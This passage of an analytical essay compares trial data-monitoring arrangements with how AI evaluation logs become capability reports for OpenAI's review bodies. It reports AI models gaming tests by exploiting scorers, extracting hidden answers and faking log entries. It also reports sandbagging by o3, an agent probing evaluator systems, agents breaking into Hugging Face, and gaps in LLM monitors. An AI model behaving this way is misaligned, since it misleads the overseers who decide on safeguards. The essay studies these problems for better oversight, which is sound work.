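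Robert Temple, another FDA official, doubted that moving the work outside the company would always make it neutral. He said that in his experience statistical centres varied considerably in whether they were really neutral or advocates for the sponsor. The speakers also disagreed about whether a university is safer than a commercial contractor. One argued that a tenured academic's job doesn't depend on how a trial turns out. Another replied that many people in universities depend entirely on grants or contracts from the NIH or industry, and lose their pay when the contract ends.

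The history of HA-1A, an antibody for treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), shows that hiring a contractor to prepare the committee's report may do little to protect a trial. Siegel writes that a private statistical firm under contract to the sponsor prepared the monitoring committee's report, and the firm's president chaired the committee. The sponsor's vice president for research and development attended the closed session and saw the results from two thirds of the data.

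The sponsor later sent FDA a new analysis plan and said it hadn't seen any data when it made the changes. The plan moved the main analysis from 28 days to 14, changed which groups of patients mattered and replaced the statistical method. The vice president and the contractor had both approved it. When FDA learned this, it tried to return to the original plan, parts of which were vague. The published paper had given a p value of 0.012 for the drug's effect on deaths, which would normally count as good evidence that it saved lives. FDA's best assessment, based on what the sponsor had planned in advance, was 0.6, which is no evidence of a benefit. The agency asked for another trial, which stopped early with a trend towards more deaths among patients on the drug.

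In the HA-1A trial, the statistician worked outside the company, but the contractor was still involved in decisions about the analysis, and its president was judging a report from his own firm. Janet Wittes, who ran a statistical consulting company, advised the meeting to treat confidentiality, conflict of interest and credibility as separate issues, because each may call for a different arrangement. In this trial, the firm's contract with the sponsor did not ensure confidentiality, prevent conflicts of interest or establish credibility.

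### VIGOR and LIGHT

VIGOR was a 1999 trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. NPR's *Q&A* (2006) reported that the experts monitoring patient safety in the trial may have had conflicts of interest that kept them from putting patients first. Ellenberg writes that the chair of the monitoring committee for an important rofecoxib trial had considerable financial ties to the manufacturer. A later trial showed that the drug could cause heart problems and death. That trial's safety panel stopped it immediately in 2004, and Vioxx came off the market worldwide.

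These criticisms are about the judges. Merck's unblinded statisticians were typically its own employees, so an employee probably prepared the VIGOR committee's reports. That wouldn't show that the reports were at fault. If they gave the committee full and clear figures on heart attacks, an outside author would have made no difference, and the question would be why the members didn't act. If the reports left out heart attacks or made them hard to find, VIGOR would be strong evidence for using an independent statistician. To find out, someone would have to compare each report with the database as of that meeting's date. Without that comparison, VIGOR is a better argument for choosing committee members carefully than for changing who prepares their reports.

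LIGHT, the trial whose sponsor published early results for a weight-loss drug (naltrexone combined with bupropion), went wrong after the committee had received its report. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which something happens in two groups, and here a ratio below 1 favours the drug. When the groups are about the same size and doctors follow them for about the same time, dividing one count of events by the other approximates this ratio well. The early results had 35 events in the drug group and 59 in the comparison group, a ratio of about 0.59. The later results had 55 and 43, a ratio of about 1.28. The ratio for all events up to that point was about 0.88, and by the end of the trial it was about 0.96.

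The early figure was imprecise because there were so few events. Its 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.39 to 0.90. The next batch's interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.91, so the two intervals overlap only slightly. A careful reader of the first report could have concluded that the drug was unlikely to be seriously harming the heart. The sponsor went further in its patent filing and claimed a benefit.

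The spread of the early results to more than 100 people is good evidence for keeping interim results away from a sponsor, but a different reporting statistician wouldn't have helped. The committee itself had recommended the release, and once the company had the figures, it controlled what happened next.

### FDA's position and what sponsors do

In its 2006 guidance, FDA says that the integrity of a trial "may be best protected" when the statisticians preparing unblinded data work outside the sponsor and take no part in discussions about changing the design. It considers this especially important for critical studies meant to provide definitive evidence that a treatment works. But it gives sponsors other options besides the exception for employees behind secure procedures. The trial statistician may report to the committee if they then stop managing the trial and have minimal contact with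 those who do. If that is highly impractical, the sponsor should write down how it will limit the risk of bias.

FDA's description of the record gave it little reason to be stricter. It says the older arrangement, in which the trial statistician also reports to the committee, "has worked well, for the most part", and that proposals to change a trial midway are infrequent. Most trials would therefore finish without needing the precaution it recommends. But a sponsor can't know at the start which trial will need a change, and a statistician who has seen the results can no longer advise on that change without knowing them.

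Until the 2024 draft takes effect, sponsors may still use their own statisticians on the terms set in 2006.

In comments on FDA's 2001 draft, the device maker Medtronic asked the agency to make clear that device firms need not hire independent statisticians for interim analyses, according to The Gray Sheet's *Data Monitoring Should Be Tailored To Device Trial Needs*. For a large drug company, the extra statistician is a small part of the cost of a major trial. Smaller companies may prefer outsiders for practical reasons. Edward Connor of MedImmune, then fairly small, said that a large organisation can put the analysis far from its decision-makers, but that firms like his depended on separate organisations to do it.

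The case for having an outsider prepare the report is weakest in small, early trials, where a committee may be unnecessary. In 2001, David Stump of Human Genome Sciences complained that ethics boards were asking for outside monitoring committees in the first human trials of new drugs. Traditionally, the company's medical monitor and the FDA reviewer had kept in constant contact during these trials. Ellenberg, who had led the drafting of the guidance, answered that FDA expected such committees to be rare. Wittes had served on some and found them "singularly ineffective" because the trials moved too quickly for a committee to do its work. She thought each trial needed a clear plan for monitoring safety, but not necessarily a committee.

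According to Ellenberg, the two-statistician model had spread to most industry-sponsored trials and some government ones by 2012. She said it was still controversial but thought opinion was moving in its favour. The second statistician may still work for the sponsor. Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company, set up an internal team of unblinded statisticians in 2017 to help monitor the safety of its drugs, and later gave it work on interim analyses and monitoring committees. *Managing Unblinded Activities Internally* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes physical, electronic and organisational barriers between the team and the rest of the company. All three authors work for the company, so the paper is more useful as a guide to how such a team works than as evidence that the barriers hold.

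### What a comparison would have to measure

Ira Shoulson, a neurologist at the University of Rochester, told the 2001 meeting that the guidance rested largely on anecdotal experience and that the field needed a database of how monitoring committees had worked. Walters wanted the guidance to build in research on the committees' performance from the start, including how often they stopped trials early. The British government's health research programme commissioned a large study of monitoring practice, *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, by Grant, Altman and colleagues. Ellenberg credits it with substantial detail about how committees operate. A sponsor can't tell from that detail alone whether changing the statistician would change a decision.

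Claims of success are hard to use because each side makes one. FDA wrote that the older arrangement had mostly worked well, and Ellenberg writes that the independent model has worked well for many trials. Both are probably right, because most trials have no dramatic interim result and no proposed change, so almost any arrangement will seem to work. Many of the commentators also had a professional interest in the answer. Constantino helped run a coordinating centre and was defending the role of such centres, and Snapinn had written Merck's procedures. Fisher and DeMets, who described the industry-modified model, belonged to a centre that provided independent analyses. Siegel's cases are more informative than general praise because they include details of who knew what and what the regulator did, but he chose them to illustrate problems, so they can't show how often the problems occur.

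Comparing trials with and without outside statisticians wouldn't be enough, because sponsors are more likely to hire outsiders for large, important trials, which differ from other trials in many ways. A fairer study would randomly assign similar trials to one arrangement or the other. Alternatively, two statisticians, one inside the company and one outside, could prepare separate reports from the same data. Researchers could then count the errors and omissions in each report and record how long each statistician took to notice a safety problem.

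Judging the committee's decision would be harder. Wittes pointed out that later evidence can contradict a decision that was reasonable at the time, so she thought the best test was whether other sensible people would have made the same decision from the same data. Researchers could run that test after a trial ends, using archived datasets and closed reports. They could give one panel the original report and another panel a report someone else prepared from the same data, then compare the panels' recommendations.

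## What can change between an AI evaluation log and the report written from it?

The score in the made-up evaluation at the start was 40%, 45% or 50%, depending on which attempts the writer counted. The writer may also have to decide what makes an attempt a success. Unless somebody set these rules beforehand, as researchers do in a clinical trial's analysis plan, the writer chooses them after seeing the results.

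### One hundred attempts, five success rates

Suppose a developer gives its new model 100 attempts at breaking into practice systems, and the developer's policy sets the capability threshold at a 35% success rate. The log shows 30 legitimate successes and 50 failures. Another 10 runs broke because the testing software crashed. In the last 10, the model passed by exploiting the scorer, for example by finding the expected answer in a file the test's designers had meant to hide.

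The writer has to choose a rule for the broken runs and another for the exploits.

| Broken runs | Exploits | Calculation | Success rate | Reaches 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Count as failures | 30 of 100 | 30% | No |
| Leave out | Count as failures | 30 of 90 | 33.3% | No |
| Count as failures | Leave out | 30 of 90 | 33.3% | No |
| Leave out | Leave out | 30 of 80 | 37.5% | Yes |
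| Count as failures | Count as successes | 40 of 100 | 40% | Yes |
| Leave out | Count as successes | 40 of 90 | 44.4% | Yes |

Each row has an argument for it. Counting a crash as a failure understates what the model can do, but it stops a team from discarding inconvenient runs by calling them broken. A team can reasonably count an exploit as a failure, because the model didn't do the task, or leave it out, because nobody knows whether the model could have done the task without the exploit.

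The argument for counting exploits as successes is that a criminal using the model wouldn't care how it got in. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, discuss the general form of this argument, "a win is a win". They reply that a test exists to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test might disappear after a small change. This reply is weaker for a hacking test than for a biology test, because finding a hole in the scoring program takes some hacking skill but shows nothing about biology.

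More runs wouldn't narrow the range of figures the writer could report. With 100 attempts, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 22% to 40% around the 30% figure. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, it would shrink to about 29% to 31%, but the writer could still report anything from 30% to 44.4%.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs:

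- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

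Discarding the disputed runs made the estimate least precise, although it sounds like the neutral choice. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Sol's standing against its rivals also depends on the counting rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

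METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its usual method correctly, but readers could not have known how much the figure depended on the treatment of cheating.

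### Choices before the first attempt

The producing team influences the result before anyone counts the outcomes, starting with the version of the model it tests. METR had access to the final version of Sol and to one it calls "railfree", which apparently lacks the usual safeguards. A version without safeguards gives a better idea of what the model can do, while the final version is closer to what an ordinary user gets.

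The model name in the log may not identify the model that ran. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) without changing the name or telling users. They also warn that services reselling access to many companies' models could deliver differently compressed versions of a model under the same name.

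Then the team chooses how to elicit the model's ability. Many current tests involve agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. An agent needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control program around the model. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. A tester who used either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models, even though using the same scaffold sounds fair.

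Scaffolds built for a particular kind of task usually beat a general-purpose one, in 11 of 12 comparisons on a software benchmark and 9 of 12 on a benchmark about reproducing research papers. A team that wanted to save time could reasonably use the general scaffold and would usually get lower scores. But setting a model to reason at greater length left its accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. Reporting that a team used the highest reasoning setting therefore doesn't show that it got the best performance.

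A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how testers combine them. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a certain task each time it tries. It will solve the task at least once in ten attempts 99.4% of the time, but it will succeed five times out of five only 1% of the time. Testers use both kinds of score. The first is suited to assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the second to assessing a customer service agent, which has to get it right every time.

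### Choices after the last attempt

Analysts routinely drop incomplete runs when preparing logs for analysis. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) do this with one line of code in the worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, and note that the right treatment depends on the purpose of the analysis. Dropping incomplete runs can change a result if they differ from the rest. For example, if a model tends to run out of time on hard tasks, removing those runs makes it look better.

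A model can also cause a crash itself. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe models that crashed a target server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the security flaw the task was about. The scoring program counted this as a solution. Someone who treated every crashed server as a technical fault would have discarded evidence about the models' behaviour.

Testing bodies define cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST. They count any case where a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. NIST says this isn't limited to breaking explicit rules in the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models for its government, counts actions that are out of scope or that the rules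 forbid. If a model looks up an answer online and no rule mentions the internet, CAISI would count it as cheating, but AISI would have to decide whether the search was in scope.

The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks for an exact answer, and even a simple program can be wrong. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in a set of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On the benchmark about reproducing papers, overly strict limits on acceptable answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of that size would take the 33.3% in the invented example past the threshold.

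An AI evaluation has no comparison group like a trial's, so the report usually compares the model's score with those of older or rival models, which other people may have tested differently. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, testers had run four or more of its models with the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks. When a writer compares scores from different published reports, the differences may be due to the scaffolds as much as the models.

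Somebody must also decide how the threshold applies to an uncertain number. The 30% in the invented example is below 35%, but its range extends to 40%. If the policy refers to the best estimate, the model is below the threshold. A more cautious policy would require stronger safeguards unless the data rule out a true rate of 35% or more. The data here don't rule that out, so the model would need stronger safeguards even under the counting rule that gives the lowest rate.

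The writer then has to put the result into words. "The model did not reach the threshold" and "the model scored between 30% and 44%, depending on 20 disputed runs" could describe the same log. Summarising can also change facts by accident, as it seems to have done in one of AISI's two accounts of the same study. The full account, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reports a phrase of refusal in 30% of model B4's logs and 10% of model B5's, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of B5's. The shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, says that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and "another" triggered the policy detector in 30%. Both figures seem to come from B5, and the shorter account leaves out B4's 30% refusal rate, the most serious problem the study found. Someone who read only the shorter account could easily miss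 the error.

Outside evaluators may not have full control over the wording of their reports. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on Sol, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.

### What reading thousands of logs has turned up

AISI's study began with 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks, with nine models from two developers each attempting every task 10 times. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Staff read a selection of failed attempts on ten tasks, then used programs to look for the same patterns more widely and had a language model label some of the messages.

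In about 30% of model B4's attempts, the log had around 800 messages, and nearly all of the model's own messages were variants of an apology for not being able to comply. The model usually entered them with the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program marked these attempts as failures, as it would have if the model had tried hard but lacked the skill. AISI called this a serious fault that limited what it could claim about B4. Since one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task, how much the refusals lowered the score depends on whether B4 refused some tasks every time or refused occasionally across all of them.

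Other models started the tasks and then gave up, asking the user for help or declaring the task impossible. Two models designed to reason at length before answering barely did so, although AISI had set their reasoning to high. These behaviours could not be inferred from the success rates.

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and published the logs. They analysed 1,634 of the logs, from three benchmarks, with Docent, a program that uses language models to search logs for behaviour the researcher describes. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle that wasn't its fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles didn't cause all of these failures.

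The researchers also found that a scaffold in the official release of a customer service benchmark contained real test questions among its worked examples. They had already finished the runs and had to exclude that scaffold from their results.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline section of the same benchmark, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline policy the agent was supposed to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the average score of 13 models, measured as the share of tasks on which a model succeeded five times out of five, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

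They began with tasks that almost every model failed, especially ones where the stronger models did relatively worse, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. But they checked every task by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same faults. The doubling is good evidence that the original score was too low, but 40% may be somewhat too high.

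GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer kept pushing for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbade. A company choosing between them on the score alone would miss a difference that could cost it money.

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating and found less than METR's experience with Sol might suggest. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of logs, with three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models CAISI checked. On a well-known software benchmark, models looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and disabled checks in at least 0.2%. The highest rate, 4.8%, was on the internal benchmark where models crashed servers. Rates this low would rarely change a verdict unless the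 score was already very close to the threshold.

Cheating rates can be much higher on harder tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks. NIST also mentions a test in which cutting off a website that hosted many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%. A correction too small to matter on one test may therefore decide the result on another. These figures come from different models, tasks and detection methods, so they can't show how fast cheating is growing.

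AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat at least sometimes. One hacking task was impossible because of a setup mistake, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It reviews logs by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results.

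Better-designed tests would prevent some of these problems. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks.

### What a complete set of logs still leaves out

A review body could ask for all the logs and still not know how capable the model is. The simplest reason is their length. AISI says many of its 6,390 logs had more than 10,000 words. If half of them did, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 266 working days to read just those. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, written by the developers of Docent, says a single log can have hundreds of thousands of tokens.

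A reader also needs material that may be stored elsewhere. To tell whether an agent cheated, you need the instructions it received, which Kirgis and colleagues explain can be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider. You may also need to know a task's intended solution. NIST found that its automated reviewers spotted shortcuts more reliably when they had the intended solutions. The model's written reasoning may be missing too. AISI didn't have full access to it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI gave METR the reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol.

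Sometimes whole logs are missing. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate from its offices. After their second visit, the investigators told OpenAI that their logs had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that even this set lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. The investigators noticed that data was missing partly because they could question OpenAI's staff. Someone who received only the logs would find this harder.

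Weak elicitation can leave no trace. The log of a failed attempt may show that the model ran out of time or used a tool badly, but somebody has to run the model again to find out what would have happened with a better prompt. In the invented example, some of the 50 plain failures might have become successes with twice the time. AISI says its own study similarly couldn't show which problems different prompts or a different scaffold would have fixed.

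The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned in writing that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately give wrong answers. A reader could catch this because the reasoning was in the log, but if a model did the same without writing it down, the wrong answers would look like ordinary failures. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

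A test setup can contain clues that it is a test. Dubois and colleagues describe a benchmark in which error messages displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. If a log contains such a clue, a reader can treat the score with suspicion, but the absence of clues doesn't show that the model mistook the test for real work.

### When a model reads the logs

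Because people can't read every log, evaluators increasingly use language models to search, grade and summarise them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system. Three reviewer models each receive a log, a list of known ways to cheat with examples, the original score and the intended solution. Each gives a confidence from 1 to 10 that the tested model cheated, with reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case of cheating if the average confidence was 5 or more.

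The choice of cutoff can also change the result. If the reviewers gave 9, 4 and 1, the average would be 4.7 and the case wouldn't count, even though one reviewer was nearly certain. A lower cutoff would include this case, but also more false alarms.

Small grading errors can move a result across a threshold. Suppose the writer in the invented example leaves out the broken runs and counts exploits as failures, which gives a rate of 33.3%. If the grading model missed 2 of the 10 exploits and counted them as successes, the rate would be 35.6%. Suppose the writer instead leaves out both the broken runs and the exploits, which gives 37.5%. If the grading model wrongly flagged 4 legitimate successes as exploits, the rate would drop to 34.2%.

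Dubois and colleagues list many faults that evaluators have seen in grading models. Some graders start doing the task in the log instead of judging it, or refuse to analyse the content. They can miss things in the middle of a long text and report things that clearly aren't there. They may also be biased towards longer answers, and sometimes towards their own output or that of similar models. A developer that grades a new model with a closely related one therefore has particular reason to check for bias.

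Their main remedy is to have people label a sample of logs and compare those labels with the model's. The sample should include logs in which the model found nothing, since otherwise nobody would discover what it had missed. Ideally, the people labelling the logs shouldn't know how the model labelled them or what the researcher hopes to find, just as the experts who classify deaths in a clinical trial don't know which treatment each patient received. Evaluators should also repeat the check whenever they change the grading model.

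AISI estimated how many cases of cheating its monitor would miss by testing it on examples that people had already identified. That estimate can't cover kinds of cheating that people had also missed, so AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds. Asking the tested model doesn't solve this problem, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't discuss it.

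Critics of automated log reading object that somebody still has to evaluate the evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a particular behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent can still be a competent grader. This is a good answer to doubts about the grader's ability, but it doesn't help when the grader shares the tested model's blind spots, or when the team producing the results chooses the grader, writes its instructions and decides which of its findings to report.

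A summary is harder to check than a grade. If a model labels a run as cheating and cites message 212, a person can read that message. When a model condenses 1,000 logs into two pages, the most important error may be something it left out, and no citation will point to an omission. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the log, but only people with access to the log can use it.

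The Hugging Face investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyze around 1,300 extremely long logs, so they had to leave much of the work to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They found that the tested agents had faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the logs, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the faking that the investigators saw was on a small scale. The tested agents had expected an automated grader to check their logs to see whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check.

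## What do AI developers' review bodies see, and who prepares it?

OpenAI's review body reads a Capabilities Report, but the company's published policy doesn't identify who writes the report. That policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the most severe risks from OpenAI's models and states that test results "are compiled into a Capabilities Report". The first version, from December 2023, named the team that did this work.

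Policies of this kind set out how a company will keep the risks from its most advanced models acceptable. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve examples. To the extent that OpenAI's documents show who writes these reports, they show it only for OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may handle their equivalent reports quite differently. OpenAI notes that its reports parallel the ones in Anthropic's policy, but two companies can use the same kind of report and have very different people write it.

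### From the test to the Capabilities Report

The 2025 framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a lower capability threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI says it won't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

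Before release, every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests that OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. This prevents anyone from raising the threshold after seeing the model's results, as a clinical trial's analysis plan would. But a trial's plan normally also specifies which participants to count, and the framework has no rule on which attempts to count.

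In the invented hacking test, 10 runs crashed and the model exploited the scorer in another 10. A writer who excludes only the crashed runs reports 33.3%, below the 35% threshold, while one who excludes both groups reports 37.5%. Even if OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, the writer could still determine whether the model exceeds it by choosing which runs to exclude.

OpenAI is more specific about elicitation. Tests should use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. If the company follows these rules, a review body should rarely face the problem AISI had with model B4, when the scoring program recorded the model's apologies as failures. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold. If a model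 deliberately underperforms, OpenAI suggests either using an elicitation method that overcomes this or making a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

The Capabilities Report contains the test results and "any noteworthy observations" that should affect how a reader interprets them. It would include the 20 disputed runs as an observation if whoever compiles the report considers them noteworthy. A team that had always counted exploits as failures might not think to mention these runs.

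The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. It judges all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were, so it isn't bound by the scores. But if the automated tests fall below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action.

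A wrongly low score is therefore less likely to be checked again than a wrongly high one. Suppose the automated tests catch 90% of the models that have reached a threshold. One in ten such models would score too low, and the group could close that case based on the report alone. The group could still ask for deeper tests, but it would need a reason to be suspicious, and the report is the most likely source of one.

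Some models may never get a report. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance what AI can do (even those OpenAI uses only internally), and minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The advisory group decides unclear cases. Someone has to notice a minor update's unexpected ability before the framework covers it, but the obvious way to notice it would be to run the full set of tests.

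### What the advisory group can ask for

The group's job is to review relevant reports, including the Capabilities Report, and "all other relevant materials". It can also order what OpenAI calls deep dives, which may include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, evaluations by outside organisations and any other activity the group requests. A trial's monitoring committee can similarly ask for further analyses.

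In a trial with an independent reporting statistician, though, the statistician runs the extra analysis. They already hold the data and work outside the sponsor, so the sponsor may never learn that the committee asked for it. The framework doesn't specify who at OpenAI carries out the group's requests, so the team that compiled the first report might well compile the second. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper capability tests, it promises to work with outside evaluators on them "when available and feasible".

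The group may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. OpenAI warns that these experts may know their own field, such as biology, better than AI. A biologist can tell whether test questions have much to do with real laboratory work, which an AI team might get badly wrong, but would be less likely to suspect that a bad scaffold had lowered the score. The framework leaves open how much of the underlying record the experts receive. An expert who received only the report could find a weak argument in it but would be unlikely to notice that a run was missing.

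The text also leaves open whether the group's members ever read the logs. The phrase "all other relevant materials" is broad enough to include the logs, but the group may get them whenever it asks or may never have asked.

The framework requires strict record-keeping and separation of roles for protecting models and monitoring agents, but has no equivalent rule for the Capabilities Report. For High models, OpenAI limits access to systems and data by job function, follows the principle of separation of duties, and has outside auditors regularly check its security controls. The framework also lists a database of the model's actions that nobody can edit as one possible safeguard against a misbehaving model. OpenAI is therefore familiar with most of the measures a firewall would need.

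OpenAI's employees could be a useful check on what the group is told. OpenAI says it will document the reports that go to the group, together with the group's decision and reasoning, and that any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An engineer who remembered that a tenth of the hacking runs had crashed could ask for the summary, see that it didn't mention the crashes, and complain through the company's procedure for raising concerns. This depends on somebody knowing about the crashes and thinking to ask, but employees are the people most likely to know. A drug trial has no similar check, because almost everyone near the trial is kept from seeing the results.

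If a model reaches a threshold, the group receives a second document, the Safeguards Report. It should list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the risk that remains and any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI writes "we compile" about this report, which makes the company responsible, but it doesn't name the team. Authorship may matter more for this report than for the first, because the remaining risk is largely a matter of judgement, whereas someone could check the score from a hacking test. The people who built the safeguards are also the obvious ones to write about how well they work.

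### Who chooses the judges, and who decides

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Members serve for a year and leadership can reappoint them. If the group can't agree, the chair makes the final decision on its behalf.

The group only makes recommendations, and leadership makes all the final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster". One argument for this rule is that a committee that could block a release by failing to reach a decision would have a veto without having to justify it. The rule also lets a release go ahead before the group has finished reviewing the evidence.

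Trial sponsors have much of the same power. They usually pick and pay the members of the monitoring committee, and they can reject its advice. The larger difference from OpenAI's arrangement is where the members work. Most members of a trial committee have jobs elsewhere, so they may lose a fee or a future invitation if they make a recommendation the sponsor dislikes. Members of OpenAI's advisory group are leaders at the company whose product they judge, and some may run teams that worked on the model or tested it. The framework has no rule about members stepping aside in that case, though the company may have one in another document.

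Insiders have an advantage over trial committees. A member who has built evaluations will know that a crash can mean several things, and can quickly ask a colleague about it. Whether this makes up for their reduced independence depends on whether they use it, and OpenAI doesn't publish the group's deliberations. Its public reports, which it may redact or summarise, give the scope of the testing, the results in each area and the reasons for the release decision.

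### What reaches the board

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. It began as an ordinary board committee in May 2024 and became an independent oversight committee a few months later, under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, the company's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, as they had for o1-preview, and the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied.

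Under the 2025 framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership. The board can reverse a decision where necessary. This gives the board more power than a trial's monitoring committee, whose advice the trial sponsor can reject.

Information passes through more steps before it reaches the board committee. Suppose the hacking test's report gives 33.3% and mentions the 20 disputed runs in a note. The advisory group discusses the note and recommends treating the model as below High, and the chief executive accepts the recommendation. The board committee's briefing then includes a line that the model didn't reach High in cybersecurity. Nobody in this hypothetical case has misreported anything, but the briefing omits the disputed runs.

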